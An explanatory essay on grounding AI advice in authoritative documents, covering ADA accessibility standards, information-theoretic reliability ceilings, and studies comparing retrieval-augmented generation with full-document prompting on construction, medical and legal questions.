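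A specification used for giving advice needs four properties. It needs authority, meaning that its issuer has the power or standing to decide what is correct. It needs a version, so that a reader can tell whether it is in force, and a scope, which is the set of cases it covers. It must also be precise enough that two careful people would usually agree on whether an answer conforms to it.

The US Department of Justice's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design* (2010) is a good test of this definition. It contains the accessibility requirements for buildings under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), and most of them are measurements. According to the department's *Appendix B to Part 36*, a commentary on the changes since the 1991 edition, grab bars must be between 33 and 36 inches above the floor, and a control that people reach from the side can be at most 48 inches high.

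| Document | Authority | Version | Scope | Precise enough to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA Standards | Federal regulation | Depends on when construction starts | New and altered public and commercial buildings | Mostly |
| Clinical guideline | A medical body, though doctors may depart from it | Usually dated | One condition and a group of patients | Doses and thresholds, but not "consider treatment" |
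| Product manual | The manufacturer | Tied to a model or software release | One product | Usually |
| Popular blog post | None | Sometimes dated | Often unclear | Sometimes |

Even the ADA Standards are imprecise in places. Full compliance is unnecessary where it would be "structurally impracticable", meaning that unusual terrain prevents it. Designers may also use alternatives that give substantially equivalent access, and the department declined to create a procedure for deciding which alternatives qualify. The clinical guideline also mixes exact and loose provisions. The definition therefore applies better to individual provisions than to whole documents.

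The 48-inch limit is correct because the regulation sets it. A product manual has a different weakness because it describes a product that already exists, so it can be wrong, for example by listing a menu item that the device does not have.

The blog post fails because it lacks authority, even if everything in it is true. A blogger may copy the 48-inch limit correctly, but a reader would have to consult the Standards to confirm it. A faithful copy of an official text, however, can stand in for the original. Corada's *Element-by-Element Safe Harbor for Existing Facilities*, for instance, reproduces the department's own guide for local governments on a web page. The page's authority comes from the department and lasts only as long as the copy is accurate and current.

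### Supported, true, applicable and sufficient

Grounding means basing an answer on supplied source material so that a reader can trace each claim to it. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, gives an exact test of grounding. An answer is grounded if every claim it makes is either in the evidence authorised for the question or follows from that evidence by permitted steps of reasoning.

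In one of his examples, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the system retrieves documents that cover the country's population and largest cities but do not mention its government. The model correctly answers "Canberra", but the answer comes from its parameters, and nothing in the documents supports it. A checker that compares the answer with the evidence would mark it as unsupported. This is the right result, because a model that fills gaps from memory will also do so when its memory is wrong.

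An answer can also be grounded but false. Karpowicz imagines a document that wrongly states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. An answer that repeats this for the summit of Everest is grounded in the document but false, since water boils there at about 70°C. An outdated standard has the same effect. Corada notes that the 1991 ADA Standards allowed light switches and thermostats up to 54 inches high. Suppose a town starts building a library in 2026 and asks an assistant that has only the 1991 edition how high the switches can be. The answer "54 inches" would be fully supported by that edition, but the town might have to move every switch.

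A claim can be supported and true without applying to the person who asked. Suppose the assistant now has the 2010 edition, and the manager of a town library built in 2005 asks about thermostats mounted at 52 inches. The current maximum is 48 inches, but the *Pocket Guide to the 2010 ADA Standards* reprints a "safe harbor" rule for existing buildings, which covers unaltered elements that comply with the 1991 Standards. If the assistant gives only the current maximum, the manager could pay to move thermostats that can lawfully stay where they are.

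Even an applicable claim may not be enough to act on. An electrician in the new library who learns only that outlets can be at most 48 inches high could install one at 12 inches, which would violate the Standards' 15-inch minimum for a side reach.

An answer works when it is true, applicable and sufficient, whether or not a source supports it. Support is useful because someone can check it using only the answer and the source. Karpowicz proves that a program can check support without access to the truth if the answer makes a finite number of claims and the program can decide whether each one follows from the evidence. The second condition is easy to meet for a number in a table and much harder for ordinary prose.

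### The argument for grounding

The case for grounding advice in specifications has five premises:

1. A document fixes the right answer.
2. The model does not reliably hold that document's content.
3. A system can find the right document and supply it to the model.
4. The model will answer from the document and not beyond it.
5. Someone can then check the answer against the document.

If all five premises hold, the answer will be correct, the model could not have been trusted to give it from memory, and a person or program can confirm it without relying on the model. For the advice to also be operationally reliable, the first premise has to mean that the document determines the answer for this person's case, including everything they need to act.

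Correctness depends on the first, third and fourth premises. The second explains why grounding is worthwhile, because a model that already held every current rule could answer from memory, and the document would only be useful for checking. The fifth provides a way to catch some, but not all, errors.

Suppose that 95% of questions have a document that settles them, that the system finds the right document for 95% of those, and that the model keeps to it 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, 50 have no document that settles them, the system supplies the wrong document for about 48, and the model departs from the right document on about 45. All three premises hold for the remaining 857 or so. A perfect check of the answers against the supplied documents would catch the 45 departures. In the other two groups, the answer may agree with whatever document the model received, so up to 98 unreliable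 answers could still pass, though some of them would be right by luck.

Karpowicz gives a theoretical reason for using an outside document. Whether a claim is true depends on the world, so in the worst case no signal inside the model can certify it, although such signals can be informative on average. He also considers a system that shows users the retrieved passages word for word before the model summarises them. Users can then check the summary against the passages, but those who cannot follow a technical passage may still accept a misleading summary. The fifth premise therefore depends on how well the person checking understands the source.

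The last four premises are about models, search systems and checkers, so experiments can test them and better technology can bring them closer to true. New York's MyCity chatbot made basic errors despite the promise of official sources, which is a reason not to take the third and fourth for granted. The first premise is about the question itself, so if no document settles the answer, a better model will not change that.

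### How much of an answer a document can settle

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates uncertainty that more information could remove from uncertainty that nothing can remove. It measures uncertainty in bits, the units of information theory. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, so choosing among 16 equally likely answers involves four bits.

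The reliability ceiling, R*, is the share of the uncertainty about the right answer that the prompt removes:

R* = I(X; Y) ÷ H(Y)

Here X is the prompt and Y the right answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone has seen the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the amount that the prompt removes. A model that sees only the prompt cannot provide more information about the right answer than the prompt contains, so no model can exceed the ceiling, however large it is. Majumdar then divides the shortfall into two parts:

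1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

The missing reliability is the sum of two parts. The first, δᵣ, comes from information that exists but is not in the prompt, such as the text of a rule or a fact about the user, and more context can remove it. The second, δᵤ, comes from matters that have no fixed answer, such as taste, and remains however much context is added.

Suppose someone with an injury asks for advice, and a complete reply has to get four independent choices right, each between two equally likely options. The total uncertainty is then four bits.

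| Choice | What settles it | Ceiling once this is known | Best chance of getting all four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury claim or property claim | The question | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| Old form or new form | The court's current rules | 0.50 | 25% |
| General deadline or the shorter one for public bodies | Who caused the injury, which the person knows | 0.75 | 50% |
| Accept an early offer or hold out for more | Nothing, because the person has no settled preference | 0.75 | 50% |

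The question alone settles one choice in four, so the ceiling starts at 0.25 and the shortfall is 0.75. Only 0.50 of the shortfall can be removed, leaving 0.25. The last column shows that the ceiling is a share of information, not a probability of success. Even with a ceiling of 0.75, the best possible model would get the last choice wrong half the time.

The example also shows that a document may close only part of a removable gap. The court's rules close half of it, and the person has to supply the rest. A gap that depends on preferences may or may not be removable. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as information that someone could give the model, so if the injured person firmly wanted a quick settlement, the fourth choice would become removable too, because the model could ask about it.

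Majumdar proves that extra context can never lower the ceiling and can raise it by at most δᵣ. The proof assumes that the prompt and the missing context together fully determine the right answer, and that the added material bears only on the removable part. Because real questions often have several good answers, he counts outputs that do the same job as one. He also treats world knowledge absent from the prompt as missing context, although a model may already hold some of it in its parameters. The result is about the best possible model, so it does not show that a real model will use the document it receives.

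Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly, so he compares public benchmarks on which the leading models now score about the same as indirect evidence. The top scores are nearly perfect on the mathematics benchmarks but well below the maximum on most of the writing ones. This fits his theory, but writing scores might also level off because graders disagree or mark harshly. For now, the formula is more useful for sorting questions than for measuring them.

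Majumdar's sorting of tasks seems too coarse for advice. He puts factual questions and medical diagnosis among the tasks where context can close the gap, and "open-ended advice" with creative writing among those where some of the gap must remain. But a request for advice often contains both kinds of question. In the example, the questions about the form and the deadline have definite answers, and only the decision about the offer does not. He recommends that companies leave the subjective part of such a task to a person and automate the rest, which also assumes that they can separate the two.

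### When the question misses the problem

Sometimes a document answers the question a person asked but doesn't solve their problem. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) found this in legal advice in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. They collected 65 US court cases about people who had given unlicensed legal help in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. From each case, they wrote a description of the client's situation and three requests, then gave these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026.

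Of the 26,910 responses, 58% contained legal advice, meaning the chatbot applied the law to the user's situation instead of giving general information. Although 81% of responses suggested consulting a lawyer or legal aid organisation, nearly all the models suggested this less often after the first message. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the responses, and it agreed less with two human annotators (κ of about 0.6) than they did with each other (0.78).

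Four lawyers each reviewed ten conversations in their own field to assess their quality. In the foreclosure cases, users asked how to stop a sheriff's sale, the public auction of their home. Several chatbots, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, recommended strategies that would halt the sale, such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure lawyer thought the chatbots had missed the "fundamental question". A lawyer would first ask about the owners' finances, whether they qualified for an alternative to foreclosure, and whether a delay would help them, for example by giving them time to sell the house themselves for more money.

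Supplying the bankruptcy code would probably not have helped with this. It could have corrected mistakes about how to halt the sale, but the answer would still have been about halting the sale. Such an answer can be supported, true and applicable but still insufficient, because the owners first need to decide whether to fight for the house.

Lawyers in all three fields said that the chatbots did not ask for facts they needed. For example, chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries after a car accident, even though clients, in one lawyer's experience, "just focus on broken bones". The lawyers thought some legally accurate advice was still poor because it ignored the current risks of taking part in legal proceedings, which would not appear in a statute.

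This part of the study is small, with one lawyer reviewing all the foreclosure conversations, which came from only two cases. Escher and colleagues also wrote the requests to elicit work that courts reserve for lawyers, and a direct request to draft a document gives a chatbot little reason to question the user's plan. They did not compare the chatbots with the help that people without a lawyer would otherwise get. Lawyers also have a professional interest in who may give legal advice. Still, the foreclosure lawyer's objection does not depend on any of this, because someone facing an auction may well ask how to stop it before considering whether they should.

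### Advice that no document settles

If the person knows the missing fact, the assistant can ask for it. The assistant can often find the questions to ask in a specification, because the dates and exceptions show which facts matter. An assistant with the ADA Standards could see that it needs to know when construction began and whether anyone has altered the thermostat since. The question of whether the homeowners should keep the house is harder to derive from a text, and the foreclosure lawyer seems to have known from experience to ask it.

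Asking the user questions also carries risk. The immigration lawyer objected when a chatbot asked about overstayed visas and past arrests, because the user's replies would lack the confidentiality of a conversation with a lawyer. An assistant should therefore ask only for facts that could change its answer, and avoid collecting sensitive ones that it cannot protect.

Predictions are another kind of advice that no specification settles. A statute may list the defences to a foreclosure, but a reader cannot tell from it whether a particular judge will accept one, and a clinical guideline may recommend a drug that fails to help a particular patient. An assistant can give the odds if they are known and otherwise say that the outcome is uncertain. This is more useful than a confident guess, even though the person still has to decide what to do.

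Some provisions call for judgment. The ADA Standards require altered parts of a building to be accessible "to the maximum extent feasible". An assistant can quote this and explain what it covers, but two competent architects might disagree about what is feasible on a steep site, and if the matter reaches a court, a judge will decide. Conflicting rules from two authorities also call for judgment when neither has priority. The ADA Standards avoid one such conflict by stating which of their two component texts prevails, but a patient whose two conditions have conflicting guidelines needs a doctor to decide on treatment.

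Other decisions, such as whether to accept an early offer or sell a family home, depend on what the person wants. US professional rules require lawyers to let clients decide their own goals. The reviewers criticised chatbots for giving directions instead of options, and one reviewer described a set of step-by-step instructions from Claude Fable 5 as "worrying in its certainty". An expert can explain what each option would involve and notice one that the client has overlooked, but the client still makes the choice.

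Escher and colleagues suggest that AI advice may suit some narrower areas of law, such as clearing a criminal record, where the user's goal and the legal process are both straightforward. The first premise is most plausible for questions like these, because the rules set out how to get what the person wants.

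## Supplying the document: retrieval and full-document prompting

The second premise concerns what a model already knows, and the third concerns whether a system can find the right document. Researchers can test both by asking a model the same questions with and without the document.

The two common ways to supply the document are retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model a few passages chosen by a search, and full-document prompting, which gives it the whole text.

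### How retrieval works

Suppose an inspector on a bridge project asks, "What diameter tie off cable is used for fall protection?" Workers clip their harnesses to this cable, and its diameter is somewhere in the project's drawings.

A RAG system prepares the documents before anyone asks a question. It splits them into passages, or chunks, typically of a few hundred words at most. Neighbouring chunks often overlap, so a sentence cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next. The system then turns each chunk into an embedding and stores it.

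When the question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding too and ranks the chunks by their cosine similarity to it. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question's embedding is (4, 3), three chunks might compare with it like this:

| Chunk (invented) | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-off cable and anchors | (5, 3) | 29 ÷ (5 × 5.83) = 0.99 |
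| Guardrail heights | (1, 4) | 16 ÷ (5 × 4.12) = 0.78 |
| Asphalt testing | (−2, 3) | 1 ÷ (5 × 3.61) = 0.06 |

The system copies the top few chunks, often five or ten, into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from those chunks. The model's parameters stay the same, so an agency that revises its drawings only has to replace the stored chunks.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under this name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and paired a search over them with BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the system answered 44.5% correctly, compared with 34.5% for T5, a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters.

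Their system differs from most current ones in how it uses the passages. It computed the probability of an answer as a weighted average over the retrieved passages:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The first factor is the relevance the search assigns to a passage, and the second is the probability the language model assigns to the answer given that passage. Lewis and colleagues trained part of the search and the language model together to make right answers more probable. Developers today usually leave the language model unchanged and put all the passages into one prompt. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, the 2020 system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, so it was also drawing on its parameters.

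### Newer ways of searching

Many systems now combine vector search, which compares embeddings, with keyword search, which looks for the question's own words. Vector search handles paraphrase better, while keyword search is good at finding an exact term such as a clause number. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) describe a typical system of this kind, which they built to search a German cancer guideline.

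Their system runs both searches and merges the two ranked lists. It scores each passage in each list as 1 ÷ (60 + its rank), then adds the two scores. A passage that comes fifth in both lists scores 0.031, so it ranks above a passage that comes first in one list and thirtieth in the other, which scores 0.028. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, then rescores the top 20 passages, and the best five go into the prompt.

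A model can also run the search itself, read the results and search again with different words. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 116 questions about long conversation histories. When the results went straight into the prompt, keyword search beat vector search for every agent tested. GPT-5.4, for example, answered 93.1% of the questions correctly with keyword search and 75.9% with vector search. But the way a system presents results can matter more than the search method. When the system saved the keyword results to a file for the model to open, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 55.2%.

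Conversations are full of names and dates, which may favour keyword search, so the result may not carry over to building codes. Specifications have numbered sections, which also help retrieval. In *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026), giving a keyword-searching agent an outline of a document's sections raised its average accuracy from 55% to 65%.

### Supplying the whole text

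Full-document prompting puts the whole document in the prompt, so no passage can be left out. The model still has to find the relevant part, and the user pays for every token in the document with each question.

Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, measured this trade-off by asking two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. An LLM judge compared the models' answers with expert-checked reference answers.

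| Method (average of both models) | Correct | Input tokens per question | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three manuals in the prompt | 73.1% | 247,754 | $118 |
| Vector search | 65.4% | 8,399 | $4.50 |
| Keyword search | 60.8% | 8,569 | $4.60 |

Including full manuals in the prompt costs about 26 times as much as vector search. It adds $114 per thousand questions and produces 77 more correct answers, or about $1.50 per additional correct answer. That seems cheap if a wrong answer could injure someone, although Hamilton and colleagues point out that recurring costs are a heavy burden for small manufacturers. Response times did not differ significantly.

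The cost could also be lower. Every prompt contained all three manuals, so a system that first asked which machine the worker was using could probably save more than half. Many providers also charge less for text that a customer sends repeatedly, and the figures do not appear to include this discount.

Supplying the full manuals did not guarantee that the model would use the right part. Full-manual prompting produced a correct answer where vector search failed in 52 cases, but the reverse happened in 27. In some of the recorded errors, the judge marked models wrong for correctly replying that the manuals did not contain the answer. Hamilton and colleagues had supplied only the machine manuals to stay within the models' 400,000-token limit, and some reference answers relied on information from elsewhere.

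### Seventy questions about construction inspection

In *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards*, Samsami and Sayed (2026) tested closed-book answering, RAG and full-document prompting on the same questions. They wrote ten questions on each of seven public documents from Connecticut's transportation department and two federal agencies. Some documents were widely published safety guides, while others concerned a single project, such as scanned drawings of one bridge's fall protection.

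Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions in June and July 2026. For RAG, each model received the five chunks most similar to the question, with up to 700 characters per chunk. The longest document, a 247-page manual on materials testing, came to about 175,000 tokens. The manual proved too long in a pilot, so the full-document test covers only 60 questions. It would fit easily into the 1-million-token window of Claude Opus 5, although an agency's whole library might not.

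An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria, which the researchers combined as

score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × relevance + 0.15 × clarity + 0.10 × terminology

A licensed engineer rated 75 of the answers without knowing which model or method had produced them. The judge's scores were within one point of the engineer's for 83% of these answers and were 0.41 points stricter on average.

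| Model | Closed-book | RAG | Full document | Gain with RAG | Gain with full document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.64 | 4.12 | 4.42 | 1.48 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.74 | 4.17 | 4.45 | 1.43 | 1.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.64 | 3.95 | 4.22 | 1.31 | 1.40 |

Both methods greatly improved every model's answers. Samsami and Sayed call an answer factually unacceptable if its accuracy rating is 1 or 2. Between 56% and 64% of closed-book answers were unacceptable, depending on the model. With RAG, the rate fell to 7% for Claude, 10% for GPT-4o mini and 19% for Gemini.

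On the 60 questions that both methods covered, full-document prompting scored 0.11 to 0.17 points higher than RAG, and the difference was statistically significant only for Claude. The table shows a larger gap of nearly 0.3 points, partly because the full-document average leaves out the long manual, which was the hardest document for RAG. Full-document prompts used about 35 times as many tokens of context, roughly 31,000 compared with 900.

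RAG helped most on the documents where the models' closed-book scores were lowest. The average score rose from 1.70 to 4.07 on the bridge drawings, but only from 3.49 to 4.04 on a digest of federal safety rules. Across the seven documents, the correlation between the closed-book score and the gain was −0.83. Some of this correlation is expected, because the gain is the RAG score minus the closed-book score, and a document that starts low has more room to improve. Familiarity is still a plausible explanation, since the federal rules probably appeared many times in the models' training data and the drawings rarely, if at all.

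The question about the tie-off cable comes from this study. The drawings specify a diameter of 3/8 inch. Without them, Claude gave the standard diameter as 5/8 inch and attributed this to national safety standards. GPT-4o mini gave a typical range of 5/16 to 3/8 inch, and Gemini answered that there was no single standard because the diameter depends on the system's design. With RAG, all three answered 3/8 inch. An inspector who believed Claude's first answer might have rejected a cable that matched the drawings.

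### What the inspection scores measure

The 56% to 64% of answers judged unacceptable include refusals, which got the lowest accuracy rating because they left the question unanswered. After a refusal, the inspector still has to check the drawings, but a confident wrong figure may stop them from looking. Samsami and Sayed recognise this difference and write that closed-book models rarely declined. But five of the nine closed-book answers they print are refusals, and only one, Claude's 5/8 inch, is a definite wrong figure. All nine are about one document, the bridge drawings, and may not be typical, so separate counts of refusals and false statements would be more informative.

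Some questions were also impossible to answer without the document. One asks for the name of the engineer on "the second drawing", and the cable question does not mention the bridge. Gemini's reply that the cable diameter depends on the design is arguably the best answer possible without seeing the drawings, but it received an accuracy rating of 1. The closed-book scores therefore show, unsurprisingly, that models cannot guess what a particular drawing contains.

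The scoring formula causes another problem. An answer that is completely wrong but relevant, clear and well worded scores

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.0

This is higher than any model's closed-book average. If the judge considers refusals less relevant, an honest refusal would score below a polished wrong answer. The formula rewards plausibility as well as correctness, so the share of unacceptable answers, which depends only on accuracy, shows the effect of grounding better than the gain in points does.

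Samsami and Sayed restricted the search to the document that contained the answer, to imitate an inspector who already knows which specification applies. This made the search easier than it would be in practice. The results therefore show that a system can often find the right passage in a known document, but not that it can choose the right document from a library.

RAG sometimes failed even when the document was known. Given the retrieved passages, Claude and GPT-4o mini answered the question about the second drawing correctly, naming the engineering firm Lochner, but Gemini replied that the information was not there. Samsami and Sayed attribute this to the search not ranking the relevant text highly enough. But in their method the ranking depends only on the question and the document, so all three models should have received the same five passages. It seems more likely that Gemini missed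 the name or failed to connect it to the second drawing.

Only 4 of the 70 questions required interpretation, such as combining provisions or applying a condition. The text directly stated the answers to the other 66, so the study provides almost no evidence about advice that depends on an exception. The researchers also chose small models because agencies could afford them. They advise avoiding ungrounded chatbots "regardless of how capable the underlying model appears", which is sensible for questions about a project's own drawings, but they did not test whether a leading model needs the text of federal safety rules to answer questions about them.

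### Medical guidelines and stronger models

An earlier neurology study found similar gains with a model that was among the best of its time. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, wrote 130 questions based on 13 American guidelines and asked each one four times, finishing in November 2024. Neurologists rated the replies without knowing which model had written them.

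| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o with the guidelines (RAG) | 87% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 with web search | 67% | 22% | 11% |

Here the search had to choose among all 13 guidelines, but the collection contained no other documents. RAG also made GPT-4o more consistent, reducing the number of questions on which its rating varied between attempts from 33 to 15.

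Half of the questions described a patient, and the other half asked directly about the guideline. With RAG, GPT-4o answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but 82% of those about patients. Masanneck and colleagues suggest that the search is less precise for patient descriptions because they share less wording with the guideline. People asking for advice usually describe their situation too, and may not know the official terms.

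Some of the remaining errors could mislead a doctor. In one type, the system found the right guideline but did not mention that the treatment it recommended was off-label, meaning that regulators had not approved it for that use.

More recent studies suggest that retrieval improves accuracy less for stronger models. Vollmer and colleagues asked five models 50 questions about mouth cancer, with and without the German guideline. On a five-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.72 to 0.94 points for the three weaker models. GPT-5 gained 0.30 points, which was not statistically significant. The guideline dates from 2021, so all five models may have learned some of it in training.

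Retrieval still greatly reduced how often GPT-5 made things up. An LLM judge checked each answer for invented details and for claims that contradicted the guideline or established knowledge. It found such errors in 28% of GPT-5's closed-book answers and 4% of its answers with retrieval. Across all five models, the rate fell from 42% to 4%. An answer can therefore get a good accuracy score while containing a false detail.

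These results depend on the judge, Claude Sonnet 5. Its ratings agreed closely with those of three surgeons. But 98.5% of the time, the surgeons could tell which answers had used the guideline, and they may have expected those answers to be better. The judge may share this bias. It does not seem to have simply preferred longer answers, because retrieval cut the average length from 484 words to 264.

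In other comparisons, too, supplying documents helped weaker models more than stronger ones. On questions about nuclear fusion in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), retrieval raised the average score of the small model Gemma 4 from 34.7 to about 49, but helped GPT-5.4 much less. *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* (Széll, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 as a judge to compare models' answers on anaesthesia with those of three specialists. The judge preferred GPT-4o's answers 79.4% of the time without guidelines and 91.2% with them. For GPT-5.2's own answers, the figures were 95.1% and 97.1%. Because GPT-5.2 judged its own answers and the specialists had no access to the guidelines, these percentages are weak evidence of how often the models were right. They do show that a test cannot detect much benefit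 from retrieval when a model already scores near the maximum without it.

Retrieval can make answers worse when the model already knows the subject and the search adds little. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found that retrieval often lowered the accuracy of small, older models on medical exam questions and gave larger models no consistent gain.

### What leading models still do not know

For widely published rules, the second premise is becoming less true, because the best models can answer many questions about them from memory. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, asked 12 models about Hong Kong's fire safety code without supplying it. The commercial models answered about 80% to 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, although the highest scorer may have searched the web.

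The models did worse when they had to write the answer themselves instead of choosing from four options, as they would if an architect asked how wide an escape route must be. Architects and fire engineers rated the written answers of four commercial systems and one small open model, and the average accuracy scores ranged from about 57% to 65%. These are average marks, not the share of answers that were correct, because the marking scheme gave 60% to an answer that omitted critical information and 30% to one with invented content. The scores are still low for a code that has been public since 2011.

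Strong models still have trouble with knowledge that appears in only a few places. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 639 questions based on published reports of unusual patients whom standard guidelines do not cover. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without help and up to 82% with articles retrieved from a collection of 53,617 reports. A case report describes what doctors did for one patient, so it lacks the authority of a specification, and a "correct" answer is one that matches the report. GPT-5.2 also drafted the questions and judged the answers, although physicians reviewed every question. The result still fits the theory that models are most likely to err on facts that appear only once in their training data.

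The second premise therefore holds best for local, recent or project-specific documents, such as a town's rules on appeal deadlines. Advice often depends on documents like these. For well-known standards and leading models, the reason to supply the document is less to raise average accuracy than to prevent invented details and give readers something to check.

### Whether the search finds everything

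The third premise holds reasonably well when the right document is known and one passage contains the answer. In Vollmer and colleagues' test, the top five retrieved passages included the reference passages 92% of the time. When an answer depends on several passages, retrieving all of them is much harder.

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. They searched 609 articles and kept the top ten passages for each question. These contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. Similarity search ranks each passage separately by how closely it resembles the question, so it can miss a needed fact that doesn't resemble the question.

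Exceptions are often facts of this kind. A search for the maximum height of a thermostat should find the 48-inch limit in the ADA Standards, but it may miss the safe-harbor rule for existing buildings, which is in another part of the regulations and may not mention thermostats. The model would then give the library manager from the earlier example an answer that is supported and true but does not apply.

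Chunks also lose information about the document they came from. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with questions that identified one of 11 research papers by an author's name or a few words of its title. Most passages in a paper contain neither. All five models scored higher with the full papers than with retrieved passages, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the title and abstract to the retrieved passages helped four of the five. The test had only 38 questions, but this is a familiar problem with specifications. A chunk that gives a 54-inch limit from the 1991 ADA Standards looks just as valid as one from the 2010 edition if neither includes the title or date.

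GPT-5 scored 86% on the news questions when it received whole articles, compared with 60% for RAG. The comparison favored whole articles because Banerjee and colleagues made sure that the prompt contained every article the model needed, along with 20 others. The difference shows how much a failed search can lower scores, but a real system would first have to find those articles.

A failed search can also stop a model from answering a question it could have answered from memory. In *MuninAI* (2026), three open models did worse with a single search than with none. Two of them often declined to answer when the search missed the relevant document, although they could answer some of the same questions without searching. The third usually stopped without giving a final answer. A system that searches again with different words could avoid some of these refusals.

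Hamilton and colleagues suggest using RAG by default and supplying more of the text when the search seems unreliable or a question depends on several passages. For advice, it may often be worth using the search only to choose the document and then supplying all of it, so that the prompt includes the exceptions and the date along with the rule. Supplying a document of 31,000 tokens, the average in Samsami and Sayed's study, would cost about two cents per question at GPT-5.4 mini's price of $0.75 per million input tokens.

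## Errors that remain when the source is supplied

Legal research is a harder test of grounding than answering from one manual or one set of drawings. The right documents exist and were written by the bodies that make the law, but a collection of statutes and court decisions also contains rules that have expired, apply only in one state or conflict with a later ruling.

### Legal research tools in 2024

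Between October 2023 and January 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated American legal research, launched chatbots that retrieve from such collections. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or on a change in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

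The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones on which the tools did badly. They scored every answer by hand and used "hallucination" broadly, for any answer that contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They called an answer incomplete if the tool refused or gave no source. When another person scored 48 answers independently, the verdicts matched 85% of the time (κ = 0.77).

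LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Its answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more claims that could be wrong. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents.

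Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI among its products. In a statement that infoDOCKET published, the company objected that it did not intend that product for researching statutes and cases. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" claim was about the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested. Both objections were fair. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated more than the others.

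Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). LexisNexis also cited internal data, which it said suggested a much lower rate of hallucination (Artificial Lawyer, *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). The 42% and 90% figures could both be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use.

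The products have changed since 2024, so these rates describe older versions. The individual errors are still instructive because the researchers could compare each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved.

### When the right passage does not reach the model

A search can return text that resembles the question but concerns something else. When Lexis+ AI was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. A bar-exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, and Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The answer depended on the law of negligence, which the question did not mention, so the tool needed to identify the legal issue before it could search well. Magesh and colleagues judged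 that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's.

Search was still a common source of error in February 2026, when Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked six models with web search about the day's news. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of their study, failed retrieval caused 38.8% of the errors. In another 32.7%, the model found a relevant article whose details didn't match the question. The best four models still answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

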